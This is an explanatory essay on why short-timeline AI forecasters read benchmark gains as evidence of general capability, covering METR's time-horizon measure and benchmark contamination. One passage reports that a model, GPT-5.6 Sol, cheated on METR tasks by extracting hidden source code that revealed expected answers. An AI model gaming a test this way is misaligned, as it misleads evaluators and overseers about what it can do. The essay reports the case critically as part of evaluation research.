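# Why short-timeline forecasters treat benchmark progress as evidence of general capability

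## The inference from test scores to general ability

Much of the case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon rests on benchmarks. AGI is AI that matches people at almost all knowledge work, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Short-timeline forecasters, who expect transformative or human-level AI within a few years, take the fast rise in scores as evidence that AI is becoming more generally capable. Other equally well-informed people interpret the same rise as AI getting better at taking tests.

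The benchmark gains are not in dispute. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports how much scores rose in one year. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, the score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, while the median forecaster had expected 60%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, it rose from 2% to 40.7%, against a forecast of 40%.

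Shortly afterwards, Anson Ho, a researcher at the same institute, asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform, an ordinary computer chore. Ho reports in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that one agent couldn't copy the text and resorted to reading the document screenshot by screenshot. Another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. Some readers will still see the curve as the important result and expect next year's model to get the footnotes right, while others will conclude from the made-up footnotes that the curve measured rather little.

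A held-out test is one whose questions and answers stayed out of the model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no training set can contain the answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data. For example, someone posts a maths problem with its solution, a developer's crawler collects the page, and the model later recalls the answer instead of working it out.

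A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and outsiders cannot, even with Google, went from near-guessing scores to saturation in about two years. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *The Case for AGI by 2030* that GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 reached 70% in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, dates the saturation to the winter of 2025. He does not consider saturation a failure, because a solved test still shows that models can now do that kind of task.

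### From a score to a forecast

A rising score becomes a forecast of general AI only with the help of four further claims:

1. The score reflects skill, and not memory of the answers or some way of fooling the grader.
2. Gains in one field go with gains in others.
3. Skill on tests becomes useful work.
4. The trend continues far enough to matter.

If scores do not reflect skill, the later steps of the argument cannot support the forecast, because the curve then shows how well developers prepare their models for known tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns (2025) lists the ways this can happen: test questions leak into training data, companies report their results selectively, and answer keys contain mistakes. Even on a clean test, trivial edits such as new names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score drastically. Kearns describes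 the problem as one of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure.

Some evidence does support the inference from test scores to general ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and on which developers are unlikely to have trained them. Burnham's rule is that, short of outright cheating, a model that solves a benchmark can do other tasks like the ones in it. That seems right, but as Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski pointed out in the same conversation, nobody can say exactly what counts as "like".

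Scores on different benchmarks rise together, closely enough for Epoch AI to combine them into a single index, but the reason is still unsettled. If the pattern broke, AI could become strong at some tasks and stay weak at others. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a superhuman coder that remains mediocre at running a small business. Developers can readily train models on work that a program can check automatically, such as code and mathematics. Outsiders still cannot tell how much that training improves performance on work that no program can check, Wiblin says, and the companies have not published what they know. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra raised the same uncertainty in a 2025 debate, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, when asked in effect what would separate the two sides. She wanted to know how well skills learned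 from data that is easy to collect, such as games and simulations, transfer to messier tasks like booking flights.

A model could have real, broad skills and still disappoint at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is very little evidence that it can practise law, because the exam emphasises subject knowledge and neglects skills that are hard to test in a standard format. They distinguish progress in methods, which benchmarks measure well, from progress in applications, which people wrongly infer from the same scores. If they are right, the predicted economic upheaval may not arrive on time even if every benchmark score is accurate.

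Forecasters with the shortest timelines have a partial answer to this objection. They need AI to be good at AI research rather than at most jobs, since a system that speeds up its own development might then quickly repair its remaining weaknesses. Todd agrees that what matters is whether models could start to accelerate AI research, whatever people call them. This is also why these forecasters give so much weight to scores on programming tests. Wiblin replies that writing code is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the staff do as models take it over. Messier parts of the job could lag for years.

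Todd argues that spending on computing power and researchers cannot keep growing at its present pace much beyond 2030, so either AI begins to accelerate its own development by about then or progress slows markedly. A slowdown would not show that earlier scores were wrong, and AI tools would still be strong, but forecasters who expected rapid progress to continue would have been mistaken.

None of the four claims is simply true or false, but a rough calculation shows how careful people end up far apart. Let *p*₁ be the probability that scores reflect skill, and let *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ each be the probability of the next claim given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

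*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

Someone who assigns each term a probability of 0.9 gets a product of about 0.66, while someone who assigns each 0.7 gets 0.24. Their conclusions could differ this much even if they don't sharply disagree on any single claim.

The calculation leaves out evidence that doesn't come from tests, such as revenue. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026. Customers who pay that much are presumably getting useful work from the models, regardless of what GPQA measured, and sceptics about benchmarks still have to explain that spending.

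### Who reads the scores which way

Several of the best-known forecasters give benchmark trends great weight, and those who have updated in 2026 have mostly moved towards earlier dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The milestone is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

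In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, roughly doubled his estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%.

Cotra now works at METR, which builds some of the most closely watched tests of software skill. In August 2026, Cotra reviewed ten predictions made in January and found that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

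Todd makes the simplest extrapolation of the four. He argues that if recent rates of progress hold, models by 2028 will reason better than people, have expert-level knowledge of every field and complete projects lasting several weeks on their own.

People who dispute or limit the inference do so for different reasons. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI gets better at improving AI. He is challenging the workaround described above more than any particular score. Kapoor is concerned with how AI performs in use. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged.

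Ho compares benchmark research to searching under a streetlight, because researchers track what tests can easily measure, namely clean tasks with definite ends. Ho distrusts benchmarks as a measure of general ability but does not expect that ability to be far off. For three sample tasks from Ho's own job, including the article transfer, Ho put the dates for even odds of success between late 2027 and early 2029.

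Few short-timeline forecasters infer the arrival of AGI from benchmark scores alone. Greenblatt's update also drew on very large software projects that Greenblatt had set AI agents to build, and in the same post Greenblatt complains of the agents' poor judgment and "stupid stuff". Cotra concedes that the January milestones were partly chosen because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI, and does not automatically raise the odds of more extreme outcomes just because the early milestones were met ahead of schedule. Todd acknowledges that the forecast could fail because AI may never cope with ill-defined, high-context work over long periods, and may remain a tool.

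*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes much that short-timeline forecasters and their critics agree on, though the critics, too, are caricatured, as people who deny that AI is advancing. Both camps think existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, and both accept that high scores do not amount to automation of real tasks. They also agree that, before any strong AGI, systems will keep failing at some routine work through at least 2029. Their remaining disagreement is over how much evidence a score provides of general ability.

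### Three ways to read a score

The strong reading treats a score as the ability itself, so a model that gets 90% on a mathematics test has 90% of some mathematical capability. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report their results this way, but few people defend it as a considered position. A result from September 2026 shows why. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves it to work out the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) gives both figures in a review of statements by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman that AGI had arrived. The higher figure may be the true ability and the lower one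 an artefact of the set-up, but deciding that requires knowledge that is not in the score.

The moderate reading is that scores track ability with an error that forecasters can estimate and correct. Most short-timeline forecasters work this way, and Greenblatt gives numerical estimates. METR expresses performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt estimates that, compared with METR's own tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work.

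The effect on a forecast then depends on whether the correction stays constant. Wiblin gives the recent doubling time of the horizon as four months. At that pace, a constant shortfall by a factor of three delays a forecast by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 doublings, which is a little over six months. A shortfall that keeps growing can delay it indefinitely. Greenblatt thinks the gap on internal company tasks is not growing rapidly at present. But Greenblatt had also expected the factor of 20 to be about 4, so even a careful forecaster's correction can be off fivefold. In that case Greenblatt had underestimated AI, which gives some support to short timelines, but an error that large makes it hard to forecast a precise date.

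On the weak reading, scores can only rule abilities in or out. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* takes nearly this view, advising readers to treat mixed benchmarks as loose orderings or sets of milestones and to drop all talk of a "fraction of the way to AGI". Scores rule abilities in more reliably than they rule them out. Todd recounts that in 2022 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within two months, GPT-3.5 could easily answer a question about this. A low score is weaker evidence because it may reflect a poor set-up, as the lower of the two Astra figures probably did.

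Even this weak reading matters, because for years low scores were a fair reason to dismiss the idea that transformative AI was close. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that there are no longer strong quantitative signs that it is far off, and that timelines of one to four years are consistent with existing trends. Wiblin quotes the passage and agrees with it. Christiano described the situation as "flying blind". That uncertainty is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it is a poor basis for choosing a year. Forecasters have to go back to the moderate reading and its corrections to do that.

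## How task length is used to measure progress

Greenblatt's corrections apply to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of roughly a working week.

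### How METR computes a horizon

METR started with 170 tasks that a computer can grade. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes nearly an hour. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours.

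METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

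Next, each model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the outcomes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

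If *b* is 0.7 and the 50% horizon *h* is two hours, the formula gives the model a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is about 1.98. The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by 2^1.98, which is a little under four, or about half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a slope of 0.7 is at the steep end of what they saw.

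The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. With the same slope, this model, which has a two-hour horizon, would have a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed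 results on the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that when one model ran the same task repeatedly in METR's data, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that share would be about 60%. Letting a model try again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

### Why forecasters prefer hours to percentages

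Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so once models saturated GPQA Diamond, it could no longer measure how fast they were improving. GPT-2, meanwhile, would score close to zero on any test hard enough to challenge o3. METR's original tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, a range wide enough to put both models on one chart. The scale has no fixed upper limit because METR can add longer tasks, but in practice it ends at the longest task that someone has built and assigned a human completion time.

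Hours also mean something to people who have never seen the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive, though she works at METR and is hardly neutral. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale fitted to scores from about forty benchmarks, covers a much wider range of tasks but has no such intuitive unit. A forecaster can ask when models will manage a month of programming, but it is harder to name an equivalent milestone on the index.

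A more substantive reason to care about length is that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with knowing how to do any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. Across the whole suite, the logarithm of the time people take on a task accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success rates, a close fit for a measure that ignores everything else about the task.

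Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to using any such chart to show how fast ability grows. Lewis argues that calling progress exponential, or one model a big leap, requires a scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has that property. An hour is always the same length of time, but going from one hour to two may take much more or much less new ability than going from ten to twenty. Lewis seems right about this. However, someone who only wants to predict when models will finish month-long software tasks just needs the trend in hours to hold. Equal steps of ability matter once that person makes claims about the pace of AI in general.

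### The series so far

Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). People still quote the seven-month figure, but it is now out of date. In the original paper, o3 was already above the long-run trend line, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024.

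In August 2025 Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for task length at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, but judged the actual pace to be only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

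In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty about the best models' time horizons. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It also warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the two versions share 155 tasks, so the new one isn't an independent check on the old one.

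The larger suite was hard enough to measure the newest models for about a month. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest measured horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR rated at more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

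In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), extended the range to tasks of about 200 hours and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment, and models still did worse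 than people on these.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

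The rows come from different versions of the suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The change in doubling time is harder to dismiss. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by a bit more than three in a year, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. Even the slow end of METR's new interval, 4.9 months, is faster than the fast end of the old one, about five and a half months. The new interval is still wide, covering anything from a fivefold to a fiftyfold increase in a year.

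Cotra's forecasts show how hard the series is to predict, even from inside METR. The measured task length of a working week is well above the 24 hours she expected in January and close to her 80th percentile. After Opus 4.6, she raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours. With a month to go, that looks too high, at least for the models METR has measured.

### Testing the measure

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption when they reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They used a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, together with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

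They found that difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. This is an example of what Lewis complains about.

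To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian tested it on families of tasks left out of the fitting. It predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their scoring measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's published confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so forecasters who extrapolate from recent models have little to correct. Those who fit a line from GPT-2 onwards rely partly on models whose horizon estimates are unreliable.

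Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their calculations do not use release dates, so the statistical model could not have produced the trend by itself. Their method also gives each model an ability score, which is estimated partly from human task times but is not expressed in hours. When they rescaled those scores to METR's axis, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on this set of tasks, with hours serving only as labels. That would make the trend more trustworthy as a sign of progress, but it would also make the hours given for any one model less trustworthy.

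METR treats each human time as exact, which is a separate source of doubt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the effect of errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ.

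One problem is that METR averages only the successful attempts when it calculates a task's human time. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite, and 286 succeeded. A failed ten-hour attempt adds nothing to the human time, so a task that half the people failed can look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

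Another bias makes horizons look too long. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and METR acknowledges that a professional who knows it would be faster. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Whether task length is measured in contractors' hours or maintainers' hours can matter more than any of the statistical choices.

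The doubling time looks comparatively robust, but these reanalyses changed the statistics and kept METR's tasks. Other tasks can give a different rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug fixes from open-source projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench tasks were too low, which would exaggerate the growth. So the upward trend is well supported, but its speed is best known for one suite of mostly software tasks.

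### Why a steady slope is useful when the level is uncertain

Suppose a model's horizon is *h*, the doubling time is *D*, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach some target *H*. If the trend holds, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*H* / *h*).

If *h* is off by a constant factor, the forecast date shifts by the same amount however distant the target is. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at METR's latest pace.

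The further a forecaster extrapolates, the more an error in the doubling time affects the forecast, so a reliable doubling time is more useful than a reliable estimate of the current horizon. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of full-time work, takes 5.6 doublings. That is 20 months at METR's central estimate of the doubling time, 12 months at the fast end of its interval and 28 at the slow end.

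Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon because tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models. A suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together, which moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that outsiders cannot test without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger contractors, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Overestimating the times for the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

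If the horizon has risen from one hour to 40, it has doubled 5.3 times. But if the second error is present and the tasks rated at 40 hours really take people 20, it has doubled only 4.3 times, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should have been 4.4. The doubling time would return to seven months only if the tasks rated at 40 hours took people less than seven. That seems unlikely, but METR has timed too few people on tasks of this length to rule it out.

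### When the tasks become too easy

METR can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks. If a model passed every task, increasing *h* would always improve the curve's fit, so the data would set no upper limit on the horizon. Opus 4.6 passed enough tasks to rule out a horizon much below five hours, but it failed so few that 66 hours was still possible. At the latest doubling time, going from the lower end of that interval to the upper end would take 13 months.

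When models saturate a task suite, forecasters can no longer use measured failures to argue against a near date for transformative AI. That used to be a good argument, because a model that could not do most day-long tasks was clearly not about to replace a team of engineers. Its loss is a large part of what Christiano meant by the absence of strong quantitative signs that transformative AI is far off. But saturation does not show that transformative AI is near either. The results for Opus 4.6 fit a model that can barely manage a day's work about as well as one that can manage a week's, so the lack of a measured limit is not evidence of great ability.

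Tasks of up to 200 hours restore some of the lost measurement range, since a model with a horizon near 40 hours should fail most of the longest ones. But the upper limit of that range is less certain when it is based mainly on estimated human times instead of measured ones, and timing several people on a five-week task is slow and expensive.

Cotra doubts that the measure would make sense for much longer tasks, even with unlimited money. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project often goes faster with a plan and several people working on separate parts. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, and Cotra suspects that many very long projects are similarly bundles of shorter ones. If so, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making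 progress on projects of almost any size, and its horizon would rise sharply without much new ability.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Nguyen and Fithian similarly warn, on statistical grounds, that difficulty may not keep rising with length beyond the range they studied. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed rating long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder merely because it contains more work that people can do in parallel.

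## Contamination, test gaming and problems no model has seen

METR's time horizons, like most other benchmark scores, come from counting the tasks a model passes. A model may pass a task because it has the required skill, because its training data contained the answer, or because it satisfied the grader without doing the work. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

### How answers get into training data

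Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, and most benchmarks are public. The simplest kind of contamination is a verbatim copy of a question and its answer in the training data. Developers try to remove these copies by searching for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but a paraphrase or translation can get past that filter. Coding tests also often use real bugs from open-source projects, so a model can learn the correct fix from a project's public history even if the test itself isn't in the training data.

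How much a leak inflates a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model can really solve a share *s* of the questions, a share *c* of them leaked, and the model recalls a leaked answer with probability *r*, whether or not it could have solved the question. Its expected score is

*s* + *cr*(1 − *s*).

Leaked questions inflate a model's score only when the model could not have solved them otherwise. If a fifth of the questions leaked and the model recalls every one, a model that can solve half the test gains ten percentage points, while a model that can solve 95% of it gains one. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models most, and a high score on an easy test can be close to accurate even when much of the test has leaked.

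Leaks can be very large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in order, and reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from the original. The model must have learned this text in training, because none of it was in the input.

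ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. To correct for the leaks, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong and called the result an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

That correction is too harsh to serve as a measure of ability, because it assumes that ERNIE could not have solved a single leaked question on its own. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions with no detected leak gives the model's accuracy on the rest of the test:

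| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Leaked | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the remaining questions as its reported scores suggest. But the researchers counted only exact matches of the whole question and answer, so some of the remaining questions may have leaked too, and the 86% on GSM8K isn't a reliable measurement either. Once most of a test has leaked, researchers can't use it to determine a model's ability.

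Outsiders can't run this experiment on the closed models that forecasters mostly follow, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base models. The available tests are less direct. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test items and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fill them in. All three guessed right substantially more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests some memorisation, but it doesn't measure how many points the models gained from it.

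Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, estimated how much contamination raised the scores of six older models, including GPT-4o. Reddy found that about 14% of 513 sampled questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were contaminated, and put the benefit at three to five percentage points, depending on the subject. An effect of that size would matter when comparing models with similar scores, but it would explain very little of a rise like the one on GPQA Diamond, where scores went from near guessing to saturation in two years.

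### Rewriting the test

A more direct check is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K at the data company Scale AI. People wrote 2,108 new problems in the style of GSM8K without using a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After the team made further checks and matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained. The team called this set GSM1k and kept it private.

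The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, as they would if they had memorised part of it. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, dropped little or not at all. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

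The strongest models may have held up either because their developers filtered the data better or because the models could solve the problems without the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for only one model. The formula above predicts the same pattern, because leaked answers can add little to a score when *s* is close to one. The result is therefore less reassuring about hard tests, where even the best models could gain a lot from a leak.

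Newer experiments on harder tasks find larger drops. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and changes the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. Even if overfitting caused all of it, both models kept about four-fifths of their original scores on tasks they had not seen in that form.

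Researchers can also look for contamination without writing new questions. If a benchmark's questions are dated, they can compare a model's results on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff. A sudden fall at the cutoff suggests that the model memorized earlier questions, whereas a gradual one may only mean that the questions got harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing benchmarks with each other, to see whether scores on one test rise more after its release than scores on the others would suggest. The first method works only if the later questions are uncontaminated, and the second only if the other tests are.

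### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems from a larger set, and AI companies reported scores on it at nearly every launch. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

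OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

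The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identification number.

These two faults make each other worse. A flawed test should lower a model's score, because a model working only from the task description fails it, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed it recalling a parameter from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not.

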